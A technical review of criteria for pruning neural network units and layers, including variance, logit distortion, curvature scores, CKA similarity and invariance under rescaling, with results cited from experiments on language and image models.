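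Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network with 32 binary inputs to compute two features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new data, so both were equally important to its behaviour. In the last hidden layer, however, the easy feature explained far more of the variance. The two directions with the most variance separated examples by the easy feature but hardly at all by the hard one.

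Reducing this layer to those two directions would lose half of what the network does. When the hard feature was trained first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Features that were rarer in the training data also accounted for less of the variance, which makes them easier to lose in this kind of reduction. Lampinen and colleagues did not prune anything, however, and some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed the bias.

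A reduced language model can preserve nearly all the variance in the original's activations and still predict text much worse. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the highest-variance directions of the 768-dimensional activations passed between GPT-2's blocks, for blocks 3 to 8. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance, but perplexity was still 145.

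Salfati's explanation is less convincing than these numbers. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the output's sensitivity to it, but then reports that sensitivity is about equal in all directions. Importance would then be roughly proportional to variance after all.

A more likely explanation is that a few directions with very large variance inflate the total. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that a single direction held 93–94% of the variance in two layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B, and 96.2% in an image model. In the image model, a sparse reconstruction missed 1.3% of the total variance but 34.3% of the variance outside that direction. When one direction dominates like this, a reduced model may retain 95% of the variance and still lose most of the information in the other directions.

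Another of Salfati's results bears on the optimality argument because it shows that a smaller activation error can go with a worse model. In the last block of Mistral 7B, a larger language model, skipping the MLP raised perplexity by 3.05, while replacing its output with the mean raised it by 4.51, even though the mean has the smaller squared error. The mean is not always the worse choice, since the mean shift helped greatly in DeiT-Base.

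### Reconstruction error and matched distributions

Reconstruction error is stricter than variance because it can account for how well the retained units predict the removed ones. *Pruning with Compensation* (2021) refits the weights on a layer's remaining channels (the counterparts of units in image networks built from filters) to recover the layer's original output. It reports that weighting the errors by the slope of the nonlinear function is critical. This makes sense, since an error in a sum that stays negative has no effect after a ReLU, but it also means that errors of equal size are not equally harmful.

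Small errors in individual layers can add up to a large error in the whole network. Salfati replaced transformer blocks one after another with linear maps fitted to their activations. The first map explained 94% of the variance in its block's contribution, but by the fifth block this had fallen to 60%, and perplexity had risen by 151. Each replacement changed the activations reaching the next block, whose replacement then added its own error.

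Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Network Pruning via Feature Shift Minimization*, try to preserve the distribution of activations instead. Many image networks normalize each channel by subtracting a stored mean and dividing by a stored standard deviation. Removing channels changes the sums that reach the next layer, so the stored values no longer fit, and a ReLU may then switch on where it used to be off, or the reverse. Duan and colleagues call this change "feature shift" and score channel k by

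δₖ = Σⱼ |wⱼₖ · E[yₖ]|

where E[yₖ] is the channel's mean activation and wⱼₖ its weight to channel j of the next layer. They remove the channels with the lowest scores, then correct the stored means and variances.

To check the score, they pruned channels from one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50, starting with either the lowest or the highest scores. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% left an accuracy of 70.42%, and removing the highest-scoring 20% left 32.89%. At 40%, the accuracies were 32.20% and 1.62%. The score is clearly related to how much removing a channel harms accuracy, but it includes the outgoing weights, so the test doesn't show that activation statistics alone are enough.

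Feature shift and VBP can also rank the same unit in opposite ways. A unit whose activation is always 5 has zero variance, so VBP removes it and folds its mean into the next layer's bias. Unless the unit's outgoing weights are small, feature shift gives it a high score because its mean is high, and so keeps it. VBP's ranking is correct here, because the bias change fully compensates for removing the unit.

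### Similarity indices between layers

Comparing activations unit by unit is impossible when two layers have different numbers of units or arrange them differently. Similarity indices compare how the layers represent the same set of inputs. The most popular is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) used to compare layers within and across networks. Let X and Y be the activations of two layers, with one row for each input and the mean of each unit subtracted. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then show how similar each layer makes every pair of inputs, and linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

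CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional. Reordering the units, rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it. In the example with units A and B, the CKA between the original layer and the layer without B is 0.99995, even though B alone determines the answer.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found a similar result when they deleted directions from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts. CKA detected a change only after they had deleted 97% of the directions. By then, a simple classifier trained on the activations to tell positive texts from negative ones had dropped from 80%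 to 63% accuracy (guessing gets 50%).

An older measure, the orthogonal Procrustes distance, rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It reached the threshold at about 85% of directions, with accuracy at 70%. A third index, a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, reached it at about 55% but was too sensitive to random initialization. It scored the seventh layers of two separately trained copies as less similar than the seventh layer and any other layer within the same copy.

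CKA can also be high for networks that do quite different things. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) compared an image classifier with an untrained network and with one trained to memorize random labels. The early layers had high CKA values although their filters looked very different. The researchers then retrained a classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make the chart of CKA values resemble a Christmas tree, and they could raise or lower all the values while accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%.

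Davari and colleagues point out that such manipulations may not occur in ordinary use. The risk is greater for a reduced model optimized to score well on the index.

Networks can compute the same function with different hidden activations. In a two-layer linear network, multiplying the hidden activations by any invertible matrix Q and the outgoing weights by Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the full set of such solutions and show that hidden activations can take almost any form without changing the function. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. Two networks can also have identical hidden activations and compute different outputs from them.

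Braun and colleagues also find that similarity is informative when a linear network is as robust as possible to small random changes in its weights, because the task then fixes the pattern of similarities between inputs. Ordinary training may favour such networks, but we cannot assume that a given reduced model is this robust.

Recent papers differ on how well activation similarity indicates functional similarity. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can be low even when two networks compute the same function, and that correcting CKA for scaling and duplicated features fixes this problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines similarity by how well the input can be reconstructed, and shows that this similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task derived from the input. The guarantee covers the information available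 in a layer, but a particular network's later layers are fixed and may not use that information in the same way.

Measured correlations between similarity and function are also mixed. A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), found little work on this link. In one experiment it describes, researchers deleted units from image classifiers, and CKA and Procrustes distance tracked the change in function better than canonical correlation did. No measure was consistently best across the tests the survey reviews. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that different indices often give conflicting results. A high similarity score on one index is weak evidence of faithfulness unless that index has been checked against behaviour on networks of the same kind.

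### Dropping layers that change little

Similarity has its most practical use in deciding which whole layers to remove from a language model. The usual score for a layer, averaged over tokens, is

1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)

where x is the activation vector entering the layer and y the one leaving it. A score near zero means that the layer hardly changes the direction of its input, and the method removes the layers with the lowest scores. According to *SimDiff* (2026), cosine distance is a widely accepted standard for this. *SimDiff* itself adds two measures of how much a layer transforms its input, and keeps over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance with a quarter of the model pruned.

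Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that a layer can have a very low score and still be essential. For any positive score, however small, they construct a transformer that has perfect accuracy on a dataset but zero accuracy once its least active layer, which has exactly that score, is removed. This layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while the other layers score higher because they make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

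A milder version occurs in real models. Hinostroza and colleagues removed the 28 middle layers one at a time from each of three models. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo; a perfect predictor would give −1. Layer 16 of OLMo has a very low score, but removing it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

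They propose to measure the loss of accuracy directly. On LLaMA-3-8B, with 25% of the model removed and no fine-tuning, this method kept an average accuracy of 65.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for cosine similarity and 70.0% for the original model. Its advantage is unsurprising, because it selects for accuracy on data from the same benchmarks. It took 4.6 hours on average, compared with about nine minutes for cosine similarity. When the calibration data came from general web text, its accuracy fell to 50.2%, while cosine similarity stayed at about 60% whatever the data.

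Cosine similarity also did better than three criteria that compare the pruned model's outputs with the original's. Pruning by those three kept between 53.6% and 56.2%. Cosine similarity can therefore be a useful rule for pruning even though it is a poor guide to single layers.

Fine-tuning again hid most of the differences between selection methods at this size, and even removing layers at random became competitive. At 50% removal, the differences were still clear after fine-tuning. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the fine-tuned models scored 42.2 with layers chosen by accuracy, 31.2 with cosine similarity and 20.5 with random choice.

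## Weighting a unit's error by its effect on the output

An obvious fix for the activation criteria is to multiply each unit's error by a measure of how strongly the unit affects the output. This measure can come from the derivatives of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes and that rises as the right answer becomes less probable. A simpler option is to use the unit's outgoing weights.

### Estimating the loss from a replacement

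Suppose we replace a unit with a constant c. On calibration input s the unit's activation is aₛ, so the replacement changes it by δₛ = c − aₛ. Let gₛ be the gradient of the loss on that input (how fast the loss changes as the activation rises) and hₛ the curvature (how fast the gradient itself changes). A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss by a parabola, gives the average change over n inputs:

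ΔL(c) ≈ (1/n) Σ [gₛδₛ + ½hₛδₛ²]

On the toy network's input, with class 1 as the right answer, unit 3 has g = −0.81 and h = 1.77. The estimated increase in loss from replacing its activation of 0.5 with 0.4 is 0.0895, and the true increase is 0.0899. Deleting the unit is a larger change, so the estimate is less accurate, at 0.62 compared with a true increase of 0.66.

Asiaee finds the best constant by setting the derivative with respect to c to zero:

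c* = Σhₛaₛ / Σhₛ − Σgₛ / Σhₛ

The first term is the mean activation weighted by curvature, and the second is a correction that uses the average gradient to lower the loss further. The total curvature has to be positive, since otherwise the parabola has no lowest point. Putting c* back into the estimate gives the unit's score:

score = (1/n) Σ [gₛ(c* − aₛ) + ½hₛ(c* − aₛ)²]

Units with the lowest scores are the first candidates for removal.

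The weighting can change the constant substantially. Suppose a unit is 0 on three inputs with curvature 0.1 and 1 on a fourth with curvature 1.7, and all the gradients are zero. The plain mean is 0.25 and the weighted mean is 0.85. Using the weighted mean lowers the estimated loss from 0.122 to 0.032, but it raises the average squared activation error from 0.19 to 0.55, because the constant is wrong by 0.85 on three of the four inputs. The weighted mean is the better choice only if the parabola is still accurate that far from the original activation.

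An estimate based on the gradient and curvature can miss part of a replacement's effect on the output. Suppose the unit feeds a later ReLU whose input is −0.1. Small changes to the unit leave that ReLU at zero, so this path contributes nothing to the gradient or the curvature, but a replacement that raises the ReLU's input to 0.4 switches it on. Asiaee's bound on the estimate's error assumes that no ReLU switches, so it doesn't cover this case. The bound also grows with the cube of the amplification in the later layers. If four later layers can each double a signal, the amplification is 16 and its cube is 4,096, so the bound is much tighter for units near the output.

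### When the score reduces to variance

If the gradient is zero on every input and the curvature has the same value α everywhere, the best constant is the mean and the score is

score = (α/2) · Var(a)

If α is also equal for all units in the layer, ranking them by this score gives the same order as ranking them by variance, as variance-based pruning does.

Gradients that only average zero are not enough. With uniform curvature, the mean is still the best constant, but the score contains an extra term, −(1/n)Σgₛaₛ. For example, suppose a unit is 0 on an input where the gradient is −1, and 1 on an input where the gradient is 1, with a curvature of 1 on both. Half the variance is 0.125, but the score is −0.375. Asiaee originally stated the result under this weaker condition and later corrected it.

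A negative score means that the network should do its task better without the unit, but a reduced model that corrects the original's mistakes is less faithful to it. Measuring the loss against the original model's outputs instead of the correct labels solves this problem. This loss has its minimum, zero, at the unit's own activation, so its gradient there is zero on every input.

Uniform curvature is harder to defend. For a unit in the last hidden layer of a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the curvature is the variance of the unit's outgoing weights across classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. With two classes this is

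h = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₂)²

For unit 3 of the toy network, the curvature h is 1.77 when p is 0.73 and only 0.09 when p is 0.99, so a score that uses h depends mostly on inputs where the model is uncertain. But a large enough change to the unit's value can also flip a confident answer, and the low curvature at the starting point does not indicate this.

### Logit distortion

A simpler score ignores the loss and asks how far the logits move. In the last hidden layer the logits are z = Wa + b. Replacing unit j by c changes them by wⱼ(c − aⱼ), where wⱼ is the unit's column of outgoing weights, so the expected squared change is

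E‖z′ − z‖² = ‖wⱼ‖² · E[(c − aⱼ)²]

Here ‖wⱼ‖² is the column's squared norm, the sum of its squared weights. The mean is again the best constant, which leaves

logit distortion = Var(aⱼ) · ‖wⱼ‖²

For a single unit in this layer the formula is exact, and it needs neither labels nor derivatives. It can reverse the ranking by variance:

| Unit | Variance | Squared norm of outgoing weights | Logit distortion |
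|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

If we have to remove one unit, we would remove A under the variance criterion and B under logit distortion. Removing A would distort the logits four times as much as removing B.

Logit distortion still counts some changes that don't affect the probabilities. Unit Q from the earlier example has no effect on them, but its variance of 1 and squared norm of 2 give it a logit distortion of 2. Unit P, which does affect them, gets the same score from a variance of 0.04 and a squared norm of 50. The curvature formula correctly gives Q a curvature of zero because its outgoing weights are equal. Subtracting each column's average weight before squaring would also fix this.

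In earlier layers, a unit's outgoing weights feed into the next layer's sums, so the same product measures the distortion in those sums but not how later layers change it.

In experiments, the curvature-based score has mostly done worse than the simpler ones. Before fine-tuning, it did worse than random pruning in Asiaee's DeiT-Tiny experiment. Asiaee also halved the last hidden layer of a handwritten-digit classifier, from 512 units to 256, and compared the reduced models with the original under interchange interventions. Scoring units by variance gave an average KL divergence of 0.61. Weighting by outgoing weights, as logit distortion does, lowered it to 0.58, and weighting by curvature raised it to 0.86.

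### Earlier versions of the idea

Second-order pruning dates from around 1990. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, applied the Taylor expansion to individual weights. It assumed that training has reached a minimum, so the gradient is zero; that weights don't interact, so the effects of deleting them add up; and that terms beyond the second order are negligible. Deleting a weight u with curvature h then increases the loss by ½hu².

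Ignoring the gradient is safer when deleting weights than when replacing activations. Deleting a weight changes it by the same amount on every input, so only the average gradient matters, and training drives that average towards zero. Replacing a unit changes its activation by a different amount on each input, so the individual gradients matter too.

The second simplification drew an early objection. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, found strong interactions between weights in every problem they examined. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix H of second derivatives and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. The cost of deleting weight q is

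w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 2, their interaction term is 1.8, and one of them has the value 1. Deleting that weight alone increases the error by 1. If the other weight rises by 0.9 at the same time, the error increases by only 0.19.

Hassibi and Stork tested this on a nine-weight network that had learned to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Pruning by weight size and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted an essential weight, and retraining could not correct the resulting errors. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and kept the error at zero. H is difficult to work with because it has a row and a column for every weight. It had about 6.5 million entries for the 2,600-parameter network that Le Cun and colleagues studied.

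*Neuron Merging* makes a similar adjustment for whole units. For each removed unit, it finds the retained unit whose incoming weights point in the most similar direction. It scales the removed unit's outgoing weights by the ratio of the two units' incoming norms and adds them to the retained unit's. This requires no data, and with ReLU units and no biases, it is exact when one set of incoming weights is a positive multiple of the other. For example, the activation of a unit with incoming weights (3, 6) is always three times that of a unit with (1, 2). Such a unit may have a very high logit distortion, but merging removes it without changing the network's output. Logit distortion measures only the damage from mean replacement, and another replacement may do much less damage.

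The product of variance and squared norm also has a direct precedent in language-model pruning. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, score each input channel of a weight matrix by this product and fold the channel's mean into the bias. By the derivation above, the score gives the error in the matrix's output exactly for a single channel, though they describe it as an approximation. Their method, FLAP, applies the score to attention and MLP modules throughout the network. Asiaee adds the connection to causal models and the tests under interventions.

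An and colleagues also tested how much the weights contribute to the score. They removed half of LLaMA-7B without retraining, choosing what to remove by either variance alone or the full product, and varied how they spread the pruning across the network. The unpruned model had a perplexity of 12.62.

| How the pruning is spread | Variance | Variance × squared norm |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across layers and modules | 55.41 | 57.57 |
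| Evenly across layers, manual split between modules | 48.87 | 38.31 |
| By score across layers, manual split between modules | 35.72 | 34.82 |
| By score across layers and modules | 33.33 | 31.80 |

Using the outgoing weights helped in three of the four set-ups, usually by a small amount. How the pruning was distributed across the network mattered more. A product that is exact for one matrix doesn't show how to compare errors in different parts of the network. Raw scores differ greatly in size between layers, so An and colleagues rescaled them to the same mean and standard deviation in each layer and module before choosing a common threshold.

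### The best constant for the whole network

The mean is the constant that minimizes logit distortion, but when a component feeds many nonlinear layers, a different constant may preserve the output better. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for the constant that minimizes the true expected loss, measured against the original model's predictions. This constant has no closed-form expression, so they start at the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

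They also prove that no replacement value chosen independently of the input, even a random one, can do better than the best constant. The expected loss of a random value is an average of the losses of the constants it might take, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of those losses.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. They replaced the output of one attention head or MLP block at a time with a constant. For the median component, the best constant caused 33.0% as much loss as the mean and 11.1% as much as zero.

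They explain the difference by noting that a replacement deletes information about the input and may also insert false information, which they call "spoofing". For example, the average output of an attention head may be unlike any of the head's real outputs, and later layers may respond to it in ways they never would in normal use. Most of the damage from mean replacement in this experiment came from the choice of replacement value, so a component may look essential under mean replacement only because the mean was a bad replacement.

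Asiaee's formula for c* can be read as an approximation to this search that saves compute by replacing the true loss with a parabola. Li and Janson's results show that constants much better than the mean can exist, but the DeiT-Tiny result suggests that minimizing the parabola doesn't reliably produce them. The constants are also fitted to a particular task, so one that works well on sentences about names may work poorly on other text.

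### Why scores do not add up

All these scores describe the removal of one unit, while pruning usually removes many. Choosing the units with the lowest scores is optimal only if the cost of removing a set is the sum of the individual costs. Squared activation errors add up in this way, but logit errors generally don't, because the units feed the same logits. Replacing a set of units by their means produces a distortion of

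Σⱼ Var(aⱼ)‖wⱼ‖² + Σⱼ≠ₖ Cov(aⱼ, aₖ)(wⱼ · wₖ)

The second sum is zero if the units are uncorrelated or their outgoing columns are at right angles. Otherwise it can be large and positive or large and negative. For example, if two units always have the same activation, with variance 1, and their outgoing columns have length 1, each unit has a score of 1. If their columns are identical, removing both causes an error of 4, twice the sum of the scores. If their columns are opposite, the two contributions always cancel, so removing both causes no error, although removing either one alone causes an error of 1.

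Le Cun and colleagues summed the estimated effects on the error of deleting each parameter alone. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters, this sum predicted the actual error well until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%, and then diverged from it. They attributed the divergence partly to interactions between parameters, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and partly to higher-order terms, which matter more as the deleted weights get larger.

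Asiaee measured the interactions between units in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The study used random blocks of 32 units from the 256 in the last hidden layer. For each block, Asiaee computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the off-diagonal part of the curvature matrix, which holds the interactions, and divided it by the norm of the whole matrix. The average ratio was 0.849, where zero would mean no interactions.

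A ratio of 0.849 corresponds to a typical interaction about 0.29 times as large as a typical unit's own curvature. The ratio is high because a 32-by-32 matrix has 992 off-diagonal entries, which are the interactions, and only 32 diagonal entries, which are the curvatures. Although each interaction is fairly small, together they may make the sum of single-unit scores far from the joint cost.

One remedy is to prune in stages and recompute the scores between stages. Asiaee removed half the 256 units using the curvature-based score, either all at once or in two steps of 64. Asiaee then measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which both models give the same answer. Rescoring raised IIA from 0.584 to 0.614 and lowered KL divergence from 0.710 to 0.597. The gain is modest, perhaps because each step still adds the scores of 64 units as if they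 were independent.

The extreme case is to rescore the remaining units after every removal. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, consider this close to ideal for pruning without retraining, but it takes too much computation for deep networks. Their procedure needs less computation and works backwards from the output layer. It cuts the outgoing connections of one unit at a time and measures the change in the probability of the correct class. It restores the unit only if the cut lowers that probability on average and the change is statistically significant for at least one class. All other cuts stay in place, so each test accounts for earlier removals.

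C-SWAP measures the effect directly, so it also avoids the errors of the parabola. However, it deliberately removes units that make the correct answer less likely. This helps compression, but it is the same departure from the original model that a negative score rewards.

### Calibration on only some of the classes

Every score that uses variance also depends on the calibration set. To test the effect of an unrepresentative set, Asiaee computed the scores using only images from classes 0 to 4. The test used 1,024 new images from all classes, with 500 interchange interventions.

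| Calibration images | KL, logit distortion | KL, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.472 | 0.616 |
| 2,000 | 0.480 | 0.599 |

Logit distortion gave the more faithful model at both sizes, and quadrupling the number of images barely changed either result. More images from the same five classes reveal little about how units behave on the other five.

A plausible reason for the advantage is that logit distortion takes outgoing weights into account. A unit that responds mainly to class 7 will vary little on calibration images from classes 0 to 4, so the variance criterion is likely to remove it. A large outgoing weight to the class 7 logit would raise the unit's logit distortion even though those images include no examples of class 7. This protection is limited, because a unit that never varies on those images scores zero under both criteria.

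Asiaee concludes that logit distortion transfers better between calibration distributions. The numbers support only the narrower claim that it did better after this particular shift. Showing that it transfers better would require comparing these gaps with the gap between the same two methods when the calibration images come from all ten classes.

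## Whether a criterion changes when the network is only rescaled

Two networks can compute the same function in the same way and still have activations of different sizes, much as one length can be written as 2 metres or 200 centimetres. A criterion for choosing a reduced model should give the same reduction for both. Asiaee requires the choice to depend on the network's causal behaviour and not on the coordinates of its activations.

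The words "in the same way" matter because two networks can agree on every input while their hidden units do different things. This is true of the two networks described earlier that determine whether exactly one of A and B is true, so there is no reason to expect the same reduction from them.

### Rescaling a ReLU unit

For any positive number s, ReLU(su) = s · ReLU(u). Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by s therefore multiplies its activation a by s on every input. If we also divide its outgoing weights w by s, its contribution to the next layer stays the same:

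(w/s) · (sa) = wa

In the toy network, unit 3 has an activation of 0.5 and outgoing weights of (1, −2), so it adds (0.5, −1) to the logits. Rescaling with s = 10 changes the activation to 5 and the outgoing weights to (0.1, −0.2), so the unit still adds (0.5, −1).

Interventions also have the same effects after rescaling. Setting the unit to 0.9 in the old network is equivalent to setting it to 9 in the new one, and in an interchange intervention the copied value already has the right scale. Mean replacement also gives the same result, because the unit's average goes from 0.4 to 4 and the change to the output biases is still 0.4 · (1, −2). Removing the same units from both networks therefore gives reduced models with the same outputs, so a criterion can only produce different reductions by choosing different units.

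The variance criterion does exactly that. Rescaling multiplies a unit's variance by s² and divides the squared norm of its outgoing weights by s², so logit distortion, which is their product, doesn't change. Here are units A and B from the earlier comparison, with A multiplied by 10:

| Unit | Variance | Squared norm of outgoing weights | Logit distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 1 | 4 | 4 |
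| A, multiplied by 10 | 100 | 0.04 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |

The variance criterion removes A from the original network and B from the rescaled one, while logit distortion removes B from both. Here the rescaling improves the variance criterion's choice, but another rescaling could just as easily make it worse. Asiaee proves that rescaling each unit by a suitable factor can put all the units with nonzero variance in any order.

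CKA, the similarity index, also depends on the scale of individual units. Suppose one ReLU unit takes the values 20, 20, 0 and 0 on four inputs, and another takes 2, 0, 2 and 0. If we multiply the second unit's output by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.02.

Rescaling can also change accuracy after fine-tuning. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, trained a 24-layer language model and then rescaled pairs of its weight matrices by factors that rose with depth to about 100. This changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after 5,000 more training steps the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for an untouched copy. Standard optimizers don't adjust the size of their updates to the rescaled weights, so the enlarged matrix in each pair changes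 too little for its size and the shrunken one too much.

Like logit distortion, feature shift and the curvature-based score stay the same under rescaling. Feature shift multiplies a channel's mean activation by its outgoing weights, so the scaling factor s cancels. In the curvature-based score, rescaling multiplies the replacement error by s but divides the gradient by s and the curvature by s², so every term is unchanged.

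### A stress test with random factors

Asiaee tested this by multiplying each unit in a layer of a trained network by its own random factor between 0.01 and 100, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Asiaee then used each criterion to select half the units to keep, once in the original network and once in the rescaled one. The overlap is the number of units kept both times divided by the number kept at least once. Two random halves share a quarter of the units on average and together cover about three quarters, so the overlap expected by chance is about one third.

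With the variance criterion, the overlap between the units kept before and after rescaling was 0.346 in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.374 in ResNet-56, a deeper image classifier. About 51% and 54% of the units kept in the original networks were also kept in the rescaled ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. With logit distortion, the overlap was 1.000 in both networks.

Both results are expected. The algebra guarantees the 1.000. Rescaling multiplies a unit's variance by the square of its factor, which can be anything from one ten-thousandth to ten thousand, so the new ranking mostly reflects the random draw.

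It is more informative to ask how much worse the reduced models become. In the rescaled CIFAR-10 network, logit distortion gave an IIA 0.131 higher than variance did, and a KL divergence 0.362 lower. The first version of Asiaee's paper has fuller results for the halved handwritten-digit classifier, averaged over ten training runs:

| Criterion, after rescaling | Overlap of kept units | IIA |
|---|---|---|
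| Logit distortion | 1.000 | 0.781 |
| Curvature-based score | 1.000 | 0.735 |
| Variance | 0.401 | 0.592 |
| Random | 0.340 | 0.554 |

The variance criterion's IIA was 0.776 before the rescaling, so rescaling erased about five sixths of its advantage over random removal. Rescaling by milder factors, between 0.1 and 10, still reduced its IIA to 0.617.

The curvature-based score chose the same units before and after rescaling, but its IIA was lower than the variance criterion's had been in the original network. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a criterion is good. A rule that always kept the first half of the layer's units would also pass.

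Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for individual weights in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. They score a weight by taking every path through the network that uses it, multiplying the absolute weights along each path, and adding up the products. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on a path by s and divides the next by s, so the score doesn't change. They pruned between 10% and 80% of the weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. Pruning by their score led to the same accuracy as pruning by weight size. When they randomly rescaled the network before pruning, pruning by weight size removed different weights and accuracy dropped sharply, while pruning by their score removed the same weights as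 before.

Gonon and colleagues also warn that scores based on a Taylor expansion of the loss are invariant under rescaling in theory but not in practice. The perfect overlap of Asiaee's curvature-based score may depend on the choice of layer, because the curvature has an exact formula in the last hidden layer.

### Do trained networks come rescaled?

One objection is that people don't multiply a trained network's units by random factors of up to 100 in practice. If ordinary training leaves units on comparable scales, the failure may never occur in use.

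Kim's measurements give this objection some support. In a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained normally for 10,000 steps, the norms of the paired weight matrices in the MLPs differed by at most about 4%. But in Pythia 410M, a public language model, the norms of the query and key matrices in the deep layers drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6.

However, these figures compare whole matrices, while the stress test rescales each unit separately. Two matrices can have equal norms even if the units they connect differ widely in scale. Multiplying every unit in a layer by the same factor would not change the variance ranking within that layer. But it would affect VBP, because Berisha and colleagues rank the units of all layers together, so a layer with enlarged activations would lose fewer units.

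Many transformers also lack the exact rescaling symmetry. GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, turns an input of 1 into 0.84, so exact symmetry would require it to turn an input of 10 into 8.4, but it returns almost exactly 10. DeiT, the main network in Berisha and colleagues' experiments, uses GELU, so the stress test can't be run on its MLPs without changing what they compute.

This second objection does not cover LLaMA-style language models. They use SwiGLU, in which each hidden activation is the product of a nonlinear gate and a linear term. As Kim points out, scaling up the linear term and scaling down the outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. The variance of a SwiGLU unit is therefore as arbitrary as that of a ReLU unit.

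The variance criterion also does well on trained networks that haven't been rescaled. Its IIA on the digit classifier was within 0.01 of logit distortion's before the rescaling, and Asiaee says the gap becomes large only in the stress test.

All of this is good evidence that the stress test exaggerates the practical risk. But the test is meant to show what the score measures, not to estimate how often variance fails. Rescaling can produce any ranking by variance without changing the function, so we can't infer a unit's importance from its variance without also knowing something about its outgoing weights. When the criterion works, it is because training has produced outgoing weights that are similar enough in size, or that happen to favour the same units as variance does. Whether this holds depends on the particular network, and it is very easy to check.

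The dependence is just as easy to remove. If we first rescale every ReLU unit so that its outgoing weights have a norm of 1, its variance equals its logit distortion. We could instead give every unit's incoming weights a norm of 1. The variance would also be independent of the original scale, but it could rank the units differently. Raw variance fails the invariance requirement, but both normalized versions meet it. The argument for normalizing the outgoing weights is that they determine how much an error in the unit changes the next layer.

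### Rotations and the choice of single units

Rescaling a network doesn't change its logit distortion, but some other changes that preserve the network's function can. If a layer has no elementwise nonlinearity, as in the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, we can rotate its activation vector a and undo the rotation in the outgoing weights W. The next layer's input, Wa, stays the same, but each new unit is a mixture of the old ones.

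Suppose a linear layer has two units. Unit 1 has variance 4, unit 2 is constant, and their outgoing weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their logit distortions are 4 and 0, so replacing unit 2 by its mean causes no error. Rotating the layer's basis by 45 degrees doesn't change the function the network computes, but each unit now has variance 2 and outgoing weights of norm 1. Both units therefore have a logit distortion of 2, and replacing either one by its mean causes an error of 2.

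Affine replacement handles this example better because the two units differ only by a constant after the rotation, so one can replace the other exactly. Another solution is to remove directions instead of units. Selecting the directions with the least effect on Wa gives the same answer after any rotation, because the rotation doesn't change Wa. Selecting the directions with the most variance in a also gives the same answer after rotation, but not after individual units are rescaled. CKA also stays the same under rotation but can change when individual units are rescaled.

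Transformers contain several linear representations of this kind. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the value vectors in an attention head, which carry the information the head moves between positions, can be rotated without changing the output. The method uses such rotations to suppress outliers before quantization, so some networks enter later stages of compression in coordinates that did not come from training. The residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output, can also be rotated, but according to *ARO* (2026), the same rotation must then apply to the input embeddings, every layer and the final output matrix.

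A nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit of an MLP separately, and *GaugeQuant* notes that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation of these units. Choosing single units is therefore much less arbitrary in an MLP's hidden layer, where VBP operates, than in the residual stream.

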